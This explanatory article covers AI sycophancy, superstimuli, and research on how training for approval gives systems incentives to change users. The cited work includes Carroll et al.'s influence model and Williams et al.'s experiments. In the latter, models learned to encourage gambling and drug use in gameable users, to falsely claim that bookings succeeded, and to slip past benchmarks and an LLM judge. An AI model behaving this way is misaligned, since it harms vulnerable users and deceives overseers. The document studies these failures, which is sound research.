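# How AI systems that optimise for human approval could change human values

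## What are superstimuli and value drift, and what have they to do with AI?

A superstimulus is an artificial stimulus that triggers an evolved or learned response more strongly than the things that shaped it. The usual example is a sweet that tastes better than any fruit. Value drift is gradual change, for better or worse, in the values of a person or a population. Neither idea began with AI. Biologists were already studying how gull chicks respond to dummy beaks in the 1940s. The ideas are relevant to AI because developers now train many systems on people's reactions, such as ratings, clicks and return visits. A system can get better reactions by giving people more of what they want, or by changing them so that they become easier to please.

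Suppose a woman writing her first novel shows every chapter to a chatbot. At first she wants to know what is wrong with the book. She often gives a thumbs-up to answers that point out real faults, but slightly more often to answers that praise her dialogue. The developer trains the next version on ratings from her and many users like her, so it gives more praise. A year later she finds her old writing group harsh and has stopped going, and she rates nearly everything the chatbot writes as excellent. The developer's satisfaction scores have risen even though her novel has not improved.

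The novelist is invented, but the behaviour in the story is known as AI sycophancy. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025), a paper on how users respond to flattering chatbots, defines it as the tendency to validate or go along with a user's claims, judgements or feelings excessively or uncritically. The paper hypothesises that constant validation may make users dependent and weaken their own judgement.

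### Beliefs, preferences and values

The novelist's beliefs, preferences or values may have changed. A belief is something she takes to be true, such as that chapter four is good. A preference is a ranking of options that she states or reveals by choosing, as when she opens the chatbot instead of going to the writing group. A value is a standard by which she judges what is worth wanting or doing, such as her original view that a writer ought to want the truth about her work, which she may no longer hold.

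The distinction matters because the three kinds of change are reversed in different ways. A reader she trusts can correct her belief about chapter four. Her preference may change back once the group moves to a more convenient evening. A changed value is harder to catch, because she would have used the original value to notice that something had gone wrong. The cases can look alike from outside. If she has only come to believe that the group is jealous of her, her values may be intact, and a single honest conversation could bring her back.

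### How developers train on feedback

Here, approval means any positive signal from a person that developers use to train a system, such as a rating, a thumbs-up or a choice between two answers. Engagement means measured use of a product, including clicks, time spent and return visits. Each is a proxy, a measurable quantity that developers optimise in place of what they want, which might be that users learn something or live better. Developers use proxies because they can't directly measure how much good an answer did.

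Most chatbots are trained on human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers and mark the better one. They can't read every answer a model produces in training, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' judgements. The chatbot then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the chatbot towards answers that score well. The chatbot therefore learns to produce answers that people would probably rate highly. A high rating has the same effect on training whether the answer is sound or merely pleasant.

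In AI safety, reward hacking means that a system maximises its reward by means its operators did not intend. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) extends the idea to "social reward hacking", in which an AI uses social cues to shape a user's preferences and perceptions in ways that bring longer conversations, more personal disclosure or better ratings, but harm the user's long-term wellbeing. The paper treats flattery as an existing example and a by-product of training for approval, which can arise without anyone planning it or the chatbot intending to manipulate anyone.

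### Supernormal stimuli, from gull chicks to candy bars

Herring gull chicks peck at the red patch on a parent's yellow bill, and the parent responds by bringing up food. The Dutch biologist Niko Tinbergen showed chicks dummy heads and bills to find out which features made them peck. He and Perdeck reported in 1950 that a long, thin red rod with white bands near its tip drew more pecks than a real parent's bill. Biologists call such an object a supernormal stimulus.

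Other animals gave similar results. *Fluorescent proteins function as a prey attractant*, a study of a jellyfish whose fluorescent lures attract young fish, recounts that adult birds chose to sit on a giant, cube-shaped "egg" of the wrong colour. Small songbirds that lay pale blue, speckled eggs preferred a bright blue dummy with black polka dots, so large that they kept sliding off it. The usual explanation is that animals evolved simple rules, such as "sit on the biggest, bluest egg", with no upper limit because no real nest ever contained an egg that made one necessary.

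The evidence from gulls is weaker than is often assumed. Carel ten Cate and colleagues repeated Tinbergen's experiments on beak colour in 2009. According to their abstract, which Machteld (2013) reposted on a blog, people often cite the original as proof that chicks prefer a red patch, but Tinbergen's own data were less simple. *Taking science on faith* (2009), a blog post, quotes a *Nature* news report that likened the study to an anecdote that grew a little with each retelling.

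That criticism concerns the colour of the patch. The claim about exaggerated shape rests on other tests, whose results are also mixed. In *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks*, Hailman tested several bill shapes on a related species. The standard model drew significantly more responses than the short and rounded ones, but not significantly more than the long thin one. The test therefore didn't show that chicks prefer the exaggerated bill to the standard one. Chicks also adjust their pecking quickly with experience, so the response depends on learning as well as instinct. It seems safest to say that animals respond more strongly to some exaggerated signals than to the real thing, and that tests are needed to find out which.

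*Superstimuli and the Collapse of Western Civilization* (2007), an essay by the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, applied the idea to consumer products. A candy bar holds more concentrated sugar, salt and fat than any food in the environment where human taste evolved. In that environment, taste was a fair guide to nourishment. Manufacturers worked out what taste responds to and made a product to match, far outside the range of foods on which evolution had, in effect, trained it. People can't taste healthfulness directly, so the market rewards companies less for supplying it.

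Yudkowsky argues that competition then pushes companies to make such products more addictive. A company that makes its game 5% more addictive may take half of a rival's customers, and it still has that incentive after players begin to suffer. *The age of superstimuli* (2018) gives a looser definition that covers all of this: sensory input with a large effect on thought or behaviour, usually because it amplifies something people evolved to respond to.

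Readers who discussed the idea online objected that a great many people eat candy bars and pizza in moderation, which should be rare if superstimuli overpowered human judgement. One sceptic complained that the term "superstimulus" lacked a clear definition. People who overeat often overeat bread and pasta, which humans have had for millennia, the sceptic argued, and a craving is not the same as a failure to resist. Another participant pointed to data on more than 20,000 animals in 24 populations that live with or near people in industrial societies, including laboratory colonies. The animals' average weights had also been rising, which hints at causes of obesity other than tempting food.

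The objection refutes the strong claim that superstimuli take away people's ability to choose, for which rising obesity is poor evidence. But the worry about AI requires only the weaker claim that a product optimised for one response will, on average, draw more of that response than is good for people, with large differences between individuals. The objection does not refute that claim.

A more useful reply to Yudkowsky is that people who know candy tempts them can shop elsewhere or work in an office without a vending machine. One commenter reported that in economic models of temptation, such self-control repeatedly turns out to be enough, unless people underestimate how much of it they need. But this self-control only works if people can see the temptation and avoid it. A chatbot that flatters people may also fix their spreadsheets, and the flattery is mixed in with the help. *Why human-AI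 relationships need socioaffective alignment* similarly argues that the side effects of a long relationship are hard even to identify, whereas people can at least recognise a third party who threatens them.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Let *s* be the sweetness of a product, which its maker can set from 0 to 12. Approval is 6*s*. Real benefit is 10*s* − *s*², so sweetness does some good at first, but the damage grows with the square of *s*.

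| Sweetness *s* | Approval 6*s* | Benefit 10*s* − *s*² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 24 | 24 |
| 5 | 30 | 25 |
| 8 | 48 | 16 |
| 10 | 60 | 0 |
| 12 | 72 | −24 |

Approval and benefit both rise between *s* = 0 and *s* = 4, where both equal 24. A maker who tested only the whole numbers in that range would find a correlation of 0.98 between them and would reasonably conclude that approval is an excellent proxy for benefit. But benefit peaks at *s* = 5, and across the whole range from 0 to 12 the correlation is about −0.5. An optimiser that maximises approval picks *s* = 12, where approval is 72 and benefit is −24, and it would pick a higher value if the scale allowed one.

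So the optimiser pushed *s* outside the range where the evidence had justified the proxy. A weak optimiser that could only raise *s* from 2 to 4 would have done good and no harm.

### Exploited values and changed values

In this example, a superstimulus exploits the consumer's values without changing them. At *s* = 12 the consumer approves more and fares worse, but their standards are the same as at the start. A man who finishes a bag of sweets and wishes he had not is in the same position. He has acted against his values, but he still holds them, and he will complain if asked.

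Repeated exposure might also change the values themselves. If a year at *s* = 12 changes the consumer so that approval becomes 8*s*, the same product gets an approval score of 96 instead of 72, while the benefit is still −24. The novelist is an example of this if she has really given up the idea that a writer should want the truth. In a survey, she would say she was content. Whether her new outlook is worse, and by whose standard, is a question for the section "Whose preferences should count when preferences change?", but she will no longer raise it herself by complaining.

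Exploitation can lead to change in several ways. One is that making a choice seems to change what people prefer. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a paper on how preferences shift when people interact with AI, cites psychological research going back to J. W. Brehm's 1956 work on how desirable people find the alternatives after a decision. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance holds that people adjust their attitudes to fit what they have already done. Daryl Bem proposed that people infer what they like by observing their own behaviour. On either theory, someone who returns to a flattering chatbot every evening may come to see themselves as someone who values its company. In 2010, Chen and Risen re-examined the experiments and cautioned that choices also reflect preferences people already had, so some of the apparent change may be better information about preferences that stayed the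 same.

The length of exposure may also matter. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) points out that developers train models to win approval in brief, isolated exchanges, but people then use them for months. The intensity of a stimulus shapes its initial appeal, while repetition governs how "liking" and "wanting" develop afterwards. A person can keep wanting something they no longer enjoy much, and may then revise their account of what they value to match what they want. People can also lose independent judgement through disuse, a loss that *Alignment Without Understanding* warns of. A novelist who never has to weigh hard criticism gets worse at doing so, and such criticism comes to feel like an attack.

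### Human values on unfamiliar inputs

The problems described so far come from a bad target. In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, argued that a well-meaning AI with a good target could also corrupt human values by accident.

The argument is an analogy with machine learning. A learned function, such as an image classifier, works well on inputs like those it was trained on. It often fails when the inputs move outside that range (distributional shift), and an adversary can find inputs, sometimes only slightly altered ones, that make it fail badly (adversarial examples). Evolution and upbringing also fitted human values to a limited range of situations, and Dai saw no reason to expect those values to be more reliable than a learned function outside that range.

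An AI that sincerely tries to help could push people out of that range. It could give them power so quickly that their moral development cannot keep up, or put them in situations so new that their values give more or less random answers. One of Dai's examples is a computer game that turns out to have evolved seemingly sentient creatures. Few people have a trustworthy intuition about whether the player may save the game's state and switch it off, with no intention of ever resuming. An example closer to superstimuli is an AI that searches for whatever a person would most like. It is, in effect, searching for adversarial examples to that person's values, and might find an option that one part of their motivation cannot resist, or a moral argument that is wrong but extremely persuasive.

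Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation, which seems easier to carry out than to defend against. An attacker can check whether the target has adopted the desired values, so an AI can learn to manipulate people by trial and error. A defender has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody has a clear test for that.

Other researchers accepted the basic point but disputed how far it goes. One replied that quick gut reactions may well fail in strange settings, but that people can also reason explicitly and notice that they are confused. The researcher added that explicit reasoning has worked for humans in settings far from the savannah, whereas image classifiers fail on images very close to their training data. Dai answered that gut reactions and explicit reasoning can err in the same direction, as in motivated reasoning, and pointed to cults and Nazism as cases where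 ordinary human persuaders overcame both. A different commenter asked what it could mean for values to be mistaken if a person's values are the standard of correctness. The analogy with image classifiers needs an answer to that, since a classifier's errors are measured against a correct label. Dai's argument gives good reason not to assume that human values are robust, but no estimate of how easily they break.

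### Three routes

An AI system could change people's values through manipulated feedback, engagement, or exploitable definitions. In manipulated feedback, as in the novelist's case, developers train a system on approval, and the system gets it by influencing the person who gives it. The section "Why would a system trained for approval change the people who approve?" sets out a formal model of when this is advantageous. Engagement doesn't require anyone's approval. A recommender system that developers optimise for time spent does better when anything keeps people there, including a change in what they want to look at.

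Exploitable definitions are a hazard for designers who have anticipated the other two. Suppose a developer stops using thumbs-ups as the target and instead instructs a system to do what users will endorse on reflection a year from now. The system will be talking to those users all year, so it can meet the definition by influencing what they will endorse.

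## Why would a system trained for approval change the people who approve?

A rating depends on both the answer and the person rating it. Most training methods treat the person as fixed, but the system's output can change how people judge. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this situation formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* and worked out when a system gets more reward by changing the person than by leaving them unchanged.

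### A judge who can change

The model extends the Markov decision process, the standard description of step-by-step decisions in reinforcement learning. At each step the system is in some state, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over a number of steps called the horizon, *H*. The rule that assigns rewards, called the reward function, stays the same throughout.

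Carroll and colleagues let it change. In their dynamic reward Markov decision process (DR-MDP), the person has a cognitive state, written θ, which covers anything in them that affects how they evaluate the system's behaviour, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. For the novelist, the state might be her manuscript and the conversation so far, an action is the chatbot's next comment, and θ is the outlook from which she rates it. In symbols, a DR-MDP has five parts:

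- S is the set of states that the outside world can be in.
- Θ is the set of cognitive states that the person can be in.
- A is the set of actions open to the system.
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, in state s and with a person in cognitive state θ, leads to state s′ and cognitive state θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

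Because T covers θ′ as well as s′, an action can change the person who will rate the next one.

Folding θ into the state would give an ordinary Markov decision process, but the paper keeps θ separate because people in one cognitive state can have views about what should happen to them in another. Somebody therefore has to decide whose ratings go into the total. The obvious choice is to let people rate each step as they are at the time, which makes the total Σ R_θₜ(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), with t running from 0 to *H* − 1. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward, one of eight objectives they compare (discussed in "Whose preferences should count when preferences change?"). They argue that recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks come close to it, since each click comes from the user as they are at that moment.

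### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step in the paper's main example, an AI system can either show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them makes him a conspiracy theorist by the next step, while doing nothing returns him to his natural outlook. His ratings depend on his outlook.

| | Show conspiracy theories | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob's rating | −100 | 10 |
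| Influenced Bob's rating | 100 | −100 |

No policy is best by the standards of both Natural Bob and Influenced Bob. Natural Bob would want the system never to show him conspiracy material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, while Influenced Bob would want the system always to show it to him, even if he stopped being one.

Bob starts out natural. A system that does nothing for *H* steps earns 10*H*. If the system instead shows him conspiracy theories at every step, natural Bob rates the first step at −100 and influenced Bob rates each of the remaining *H* − 1 steps at 100, for a total of −100 + 100(*H* − 1) = 100*H* − 200.

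| Horizon *H* | Influence at every step | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 4 | 200 | 40 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influence scores higher than doing nothing when 100*H* − 200 is greater than 10*H*, where *H* is the number of steps. That requires *H* to be above about 2.2, so at least three steps. Mixing the two actions doesn't help. Of the eight possible three-step plans, constant influence scores highest, at 100, and doing nothing throughout comes second, at 30. Converting Bob and then stopping is particularly bad, because influenced Bob rates the first step without influence at −100.

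If natural Bob objected more strongly and rated his first exposure at −1,000, constant influence would still become worthwhile for the system, but at the thirteenth step instead of the third. His objection would have to grow with the horizon to rule out constant influence at every horizon. Carroll and colleagues point out that influenced Bob could then raise his own ratings in response, and this escalation would never end.

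The system can even gain by changing a person in a way that they want neither before nor after the change. In another of the paper's examples, a person at first rates a step 5 if the system does nothing and 0 if it influences them. After being influenced, they rate the same steps 25 and 20. They still prefer to be left alone, but they now rate everything 20 points higher, so over two or more steps the system maximises real-time reward by influencing them. The novelist who now rates nearly everything as excellent may be a similar case, with scores that rose because her scale shifted.

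### What counts as influence

People change without any help from AI, so a change in θ does not by itself show that a system influenced anyone. Carroll and colleagues therefore compare each policy with an inaction policy, π_noop, under which the system does nothing at every step. The person's cognitive state would then follow some path, or more exactly a probability distribution over paths. A policy π influences the person if it produces a different distribution:

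P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_noop)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person. If natural Bob rated a quiet step at 50 instead of 10, constant influence and constant inaction would tie at 200 over four steps. There would then be no influence incentive, because one of the optimal policies leaves him alone.

In another respect, the definition is broad because it counts side effects. If an objective rewards a system only for acting at random, and random actions happen to change people, the objective creates an influence incentive even though changing people adds nothing to the score. Earlier work by Everitt and colleagues used a narrower test, under which an incentive exists only if control over the person's evaluations would alter the score the system could reach. The broader definition seems better for anyone worried about the people affected,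 because they are changed whether or not the change contributed to the score.

Influence in this sense may be welcome. The paper also describes Diana, who is tired and scrolling while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to exercise. She dislikes nudges when she is tired but is glad of them when she is energised. Her four ratings and the transitions are the same as Bob's. Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but the two cases are mathematically identical.

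### A more general result

Bob's case depends on the numbers the researchers chose for him, but their Theorem 1 gives a condition that covers many other cases. The theorem applies to a finite DR-MDP with no randomness and exactly two cognitive states. The person starts in the original cognitive state and enters the other only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach. After that, the person can't go back.

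The best policy that never changes the person earns some long-run average of real-time reward per step. If another policy's average once the person has changed is higher by more than a fixed margin ε, then real-time reward creates an influence incentive whenever the horizon is long enough.

In the proof, the system takes a fixed number of steps to reach the point where it can influence the person, and loses a fixed amount of reward in doing so. After that, it gains extra reward at every step, so over a long enough horizon *h* the policy that changes the person beats every policy that doesn't by more than ε*h*. However much people hate the initial change, as long as their objection reduces reward by a finite amount, it only lengthens the horizon the policy needs to come out ahead.

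Strictly, the theorem does not cover Bob, because he returns to his natural outlook when the system does nothing. If he could not return, the two averages would be 100 and 10, and the theorem would apply. The theorem also covers only optimal policies. A real training run might never find the influence that raises reward, or might find it only after much more training than developers actually do.

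### Short and long horizons

Researchers have disagreed about whether to train systems to look only a few steps ahead, an easy remedy that the theorem may suggest. Some recommended short horizons to avoid giving systems an incentive to influence people, while others gave examples in which a one-step horizon created that incentive. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of the horizon.

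Some influence takes time. If it takes 20 exchanges to teach a user a complex idea, or to wear down their resistance to a bad one, a system trained on episodes of ten exchanges can't do either during training, and so can't learn that it works. Longer episodes make more kinds of influence possible without ruling out any that shorter ones allowed.

The horizon also determines whether influence earns the system more points than doing nothing. Converting Bob takes a single step, so even a very short-sighted system can do it. But at a horizon of two, converting him earns 20 points less than doing nothing, while at a horizon of three it earns 70 more.

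A longer horizon can also remove a bad incentive, as it does with clickbait. In the paper's example, a recommender can offer a user ordinary news or clickbait. Clickbait earns a higher reward at first but disillusions the user, which lowers later rewards. With invented numbers, suppose a trusting user gives 5 to news and 8 to clickbait, and a disillusioned user gives 1 to news and 0 to clickbait. A recommender that considers only the next step picks clickbait. Over two steps, however, opening with clickbait earns at most 8 + 1 = 9, while showing news twice earns 10. Carroll and colleagues say that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

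The longer horizon works less well if the system plans for a known end to the interaction. News followed by clickbait earns 5 + 8 = 13, because the user becomes disillusioned too late to affect the score. In the paper's version, the best policy for a fixed number of steps also serves news until the final step, then clickbait. A recommender that replans at each step, always looking at least two steps ahead, never reaches a final step, so it keeps serving news.

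The horizon is a poor safety control because a real product can influence people in many ways at once. The paper describes a recommender that could use clickbait or encourage addiction. Clickbait is rewarded immediately, while addiction takes longer to build. A developer who lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait might therefore lead the system to encourage addiction, and shortening it again might bring the clickbait back.

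Even for a single kind of influence, testing at a few horizons can mislead. In one of the paper's constructed cases, doing nothing earns a reward of 1 per step. Influence earns −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, eventually turning negative. Influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15, so a developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would miss the incentive.

Developers may also underestimate how far ahead their system optimises. Suppose a recommender chooses one video at a time, picking whichever has the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. It seems to optimise only one step ahead, but the session total also depends on what the system recommends and the user watches afterwards. Carroll and colleagues show that if developers repeatedly deploy the recommender and retrain its predictor on the new data, then under mild assumptions it converges on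 the policy that full reinforcement learning would find for the long-term metric. In practice, prediction errors, changing users and extra filters on the recommendations could all weaken the effect, and nobody has yet established by how much.

### Training without intent

A training procedure tries variations in a system's behaviour and keeps those that score higher. If some variations score higher because they changed the people giving the scores, training keeps those as well. This can happen without the system planning to change anyone or concealing its purpose.

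Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with very simple learners in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. They start with a recommender scored on how well it predicts users' clicks. Its score can rise if it predicts better or if its users become more predictable. They call a change in an algorithm's inputs "auto-induced distributional shift" when the algorithm's own behaviour causes it. Such a shift can be desirable. For example, a collision alert that works well changes its own data because drivers who heed it don't crash.

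Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden when a behaviour would improve a learner's performance but the learner would not pick it up more often than chance, even with unlimited training. For example, a recommender might perform better if it drove away users who are hard to predict, but this incentive stays hidden if its training does not account for how today's recommendations affect tomorrow's audience. A seemingly harmless change to the training method could reveal the incentive, and the recommender could then learn to drive those users away.

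They built small tests to find out when that happens. In one, a learner predicts two numbers that are both zero on average, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one, the other becomes exactly zero at the next step. The learner can therefore make the next problem easier by predicting badly now. Ordinary learners almost never exploited this.

The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often did make their own problem easier. The performance measure was the same as before, but learners that happened to make their problem easier scored better on it, so they were more likely to be copied.

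Another test produced the same kind of failure without any copying. A learner played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move, so defecting gained half a point immediately but lost a full point in the next round. The researchers trained it on immediate reward alone, so it should have learned to defect. In three of five runs, however, a standard algorithm called Q-learning kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Because the learner usually repeated its last move, it tended to cooperate in rounds that its earlier cooperation had already improved, and the algorithm credited the current move with the benefit. This correlation led it to learn a long-term strategy even though it had been set up to ignore the future.

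Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender. They assumed that seeing a topic at the top of the page always increases a user's interest in it, and that users become more or less loyal depending on how much the top article interests them. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also made users' interests change faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders with accuracy above 60%. Less accurate ones caused less change with population-based training than without it. Because the researchers built the change in interests into the simulation, the result isn't evidence of how much real feeds change their readers. But it shows that using a different training method can increase this effect even when the target stays the same, and that better learners may pose more of a risk.

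They tried a remedy called context swapping, which rotates learners through separate copies of the environment so a learner that makes its problem easier moves on before benefiting. This brought the behaviour close to normal levels in the small tests, except in some cases with small populations, but it did not work in the news simulation.

Krueger and colleagues distinguish removing a system's incentive to change people from adding an incentive to keep them as they are. They often prefer the first because it leaves room for people to change their minds after hearing good arguments.

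### Limits of the model

The definition of influence needs a do-nothing baseline, which is often hard to specify. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as doing nothing, because a recommender that relies on upvotes might show it by default. They admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. If clickbait were the default, a recommender that switched to news and preserved its users' trust would count as influencing them. The baseline is even harder to specify for a chatbot that someone has used daily for years. Doing nothing could mean that the chatbot stops replying from tomorrow, or that it never existed.

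The model also assumes that the person's possible reward functions, and the rules by which they change, are known. In reality, researchers would have to learn both from data. Carroll and colleagues reply that this strengthens their conclusion, since the question of whose preferences to serve stays unresolved even with full knowledge. That is a fair point about whose preferences to serve, but an auditor checking whether a deployed system is influencing people still needs to estimate how they would have changed without it. The system can influence them without any such estimate, because trial and error can exploit a pattern that nobody has measured.

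Since θ includes moods and beliefs, it can change while a person's values stay the same. A user who rates answers more generously after lunch, for example, has changed cognitive state. Bob may have adopted new values, or he may have kept his old ones and acquired some false beliefs about who runs the world. The formalism treats both as changes in his reward function, although they call for different remedies, as in the novelist's case.

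Real-time reward also adds natural Bob's −100 to influenced Bob's 100 as if they were on the same scale. Philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves make sense. This is a serious objection to using real-time reward to measure what is good for Bob. It is a weaker objection to the prediction that training will favour influence, because software that totals clicks or ratings adds scores in the same way.

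The examples prove that a failure can occur, using numbers chosen to make it visible. They do not estimate how often real systems meet the conditions, and Carroll and colleagues leave open whether current recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies. Researchers have begun to test this for chatbots by training language models on simulated user feedback.

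## What do language models learn when they are trained on user feedback?

A chatbot company has good reason to train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. They are free, while paid raters are expensive, and they come from the customers the company wants to please. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a chatbot learns from such training when some users reward bad advice. They were looking for the manipulation of feedback described earlier, which they call feedback gaming.

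The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, which had already trained it to avoid harmful answers. In each round the model talked to simulated users, and a second language model, playing the user, rated its replies from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They then used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) to make the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. Unlike standard RLHF, KTO needs only a good or bad label on a single reply, so it suits this kind of data. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

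Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another language model, wrote about 128,000 opening situations for these conversations. The chatbot never trained on the same one twice, so it could raise its ratings only by learning behaviours that worked across many users.

### Four kinds of conversation

In the therapy setting, simulated users described a temptation such as gambling, smoking or theft, and gave high ratings to replies that supported it. The model learned to encourage these behaviours and leave out the risks. One user, a pharmacist, was thinking of selling medicine from work to pay for lottery tickets. The trained model called her plan clever and told her to keep a close eye on the inventory.

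In the political setting, the model learned to agree strongly with users' opinions, however extreme. It already agreed with them a good deal before training, so the change was smaller.

In the booking setting, the model had a software tool for reserving flights, hotels, restaurants or events, but the tool always returned an error. Users couldn't see the error and tended to give low ratings when the model mentioned it. The model learned to tell them the booking had succeeded, or to keep asking for details as if it hadn't yet tried to book. Sometimes it tried to talk them out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

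In the advice setting, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The researchers designed the setting so that users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to omit the drawbacks, which greatly increased the share of users who went ahead. Of the four settings, this is the closest to Bob and the conspiracy theories, because the model earned higher ratings later in the conversation by first changing the user. Williams and colleagues admit that it is unrealistic for harmful choices to turn out so well.

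Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. This surprised the researchers, because KTO can only reinforce replies that the model happens to produce, and the original model almost never produced harmful ones outside the advice setting. Small differences between acceptable replies were apparently enough for training to start moving the model towards harmful ones.

The result didn't depend on one model or one training method. Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, also became much more harmful. An earlier version of the experiment, which trained only on the best-rated conversations, gave similar results more slowly. All of these models are small by current standards. The researchers also tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and the models were not significantly more harmful than after one or two turns. The experiments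 therefore don't test the prediction that influencing users brings more reward over longer horizons.

### Harm aimed at a few users

Many people who ask a chatbot for help with a gambling habit would presumably rate honest advice above encouragement. The researchers therefore split the therapy users into "gameable" users, who rated encouragement highly, and the rest, who did not. They also gave the model notes that described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot and the others as independent.

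Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave properly with nearly everyone else. In one test of a model trained with 10% gameable users, the researchers described the same man to it twice. He owned a restaurant, had been off methamphetamine for three days and could barely stay awake at work. The model told him to take a small dose when the notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot. When they described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it said it was proud of him for staying clean and suggested exercise or meditation.

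Some made-up ratings show why so small a group can matter. Suppose gameable users give encouragement a 9 and honest advice a 4, while other users give encouragement a 2 and honest advice an 8. If 2% of users are gameable, the average ratings are:

| Policy | Calculation | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 2 | 2.14 |
| Give everyone honest advice | 0.02 × 4 + 0.98 × 8 | 7.92 |
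| Encourage only gameable users | 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 | 8.02 |

Targeting scores highest, so training favours it if the model can tell the users apart. But it raises the average score by only 0.1, which a developer tracking overall satisfaction would hardly notice.

If the model is unsure whether a user is gameable, the best reply depends on how likely that is. With these ratings, encouragement has the higher expected rating when the probability is above 6/11, or about 55%. The researchers tested the model under this uncertainty by removing the notes and giving both groups identical opening messages, so that it could tell them apart only by talking to them. Half the users were gameable. The trained model made mistakes, as one would expect, and behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% with the others.

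In another version, the notes didn't mention gullibility, and the only clue was whether the user liked red or blue, shown by details such as a red armband or a blue stress ball. The model learned that users who liked red were gameable, and it picked up the harmful behaviour faster than when the notes called users gullible. The researchers suspect that the word "gullible" had prompted the original model to be more careful. Protecting people by hiding their vulnerabilities from a chatbot is hard, since the model can learn to target any trait that happens to go with generous ratings.

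### Why ordinary tests missed the harm

The researchers gave their trained models two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes a factual answer when the user suggests a different one, and the other checks whether it praises a poem or argument more when the user claims to have written it. The harmful models often scored about the same as the original. When only 2% of the therapy users had been gameable, their scores did not differ from the original's.

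The benchmarks seem to have missed the harmful habits because their questions contain no sign that the user is gameable. The habits could also have been too narrow to show up outside the conversations used in training, but some carried over when the researchers moved models between settings. For example, a model trained only to give advice consistently lied about bookings. Williams and colleagues compare the result to a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. This one came from ordinary training on ratings, although backdoors are normally planted on purpose by attackers.

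Reading the model's reasoning may not be a reliable check either. The researchers let a trained therapy model write private notes before each reply, which it had not done during training. The notes nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Before telling the restaurant owner to take methamphetamine, the model wrote that he needed it to keep his job. In an extreme test, the researchers added that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. Only one of 20 replies advised against taking it.

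The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who construct arguments for what they already want to do. They caution against treating the notes as evidence of intent, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produced its answer. They had also repeatedly demanded the model's deepest motives in the prompt, because milder prompts produced vague explanations. Still, a reviewer who skimmed the notes for signs of malice would mostly have found concern for the user's welfare.

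### Attempts to prevent it

Adding safety training while the models learned from users did little to reduce their harmful behaviour in the therapy setting. The researchers mixed in two public collections of human judgements about harmful and harmless replies, which made up as much as 75% of the training data. This improved the models' scores on the public tests, so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the models were safer.

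The researchers also had another language model, GPT-4o-mini, judge each conversation and remove harmful ones before training. They tried giving the judge a plain question about harm, a list of written principles, and a five-point harm scale. In a fourth version, they kept the flagged conversations and trained the model on them as examples of what to avoid. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best, and in the booking setting it made the deception harder to spot. The model stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded, which users would soon have found to be false, and learned to steer people away from booking instead.

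The filter failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the bad conversations, but the model still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that got through. In the booking and advice settings, the judge missed many of the bad conversations, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the booking tool and that hiding an error counted as deception. Training then favoured behaviour that earned good ratings and got past the judge.

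### How much depends on the simulated users

No real users took part in these experiments. The researchers wrote the gameable users' tastes into the instructions for the model that played them. In the overspending scenarios, for example, they told it that the user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. So the experiments can't show how many people reward such encouragement, but they do show that a common kind of training will lead a chatbot to exploit such people if they exist and it can recognise them.

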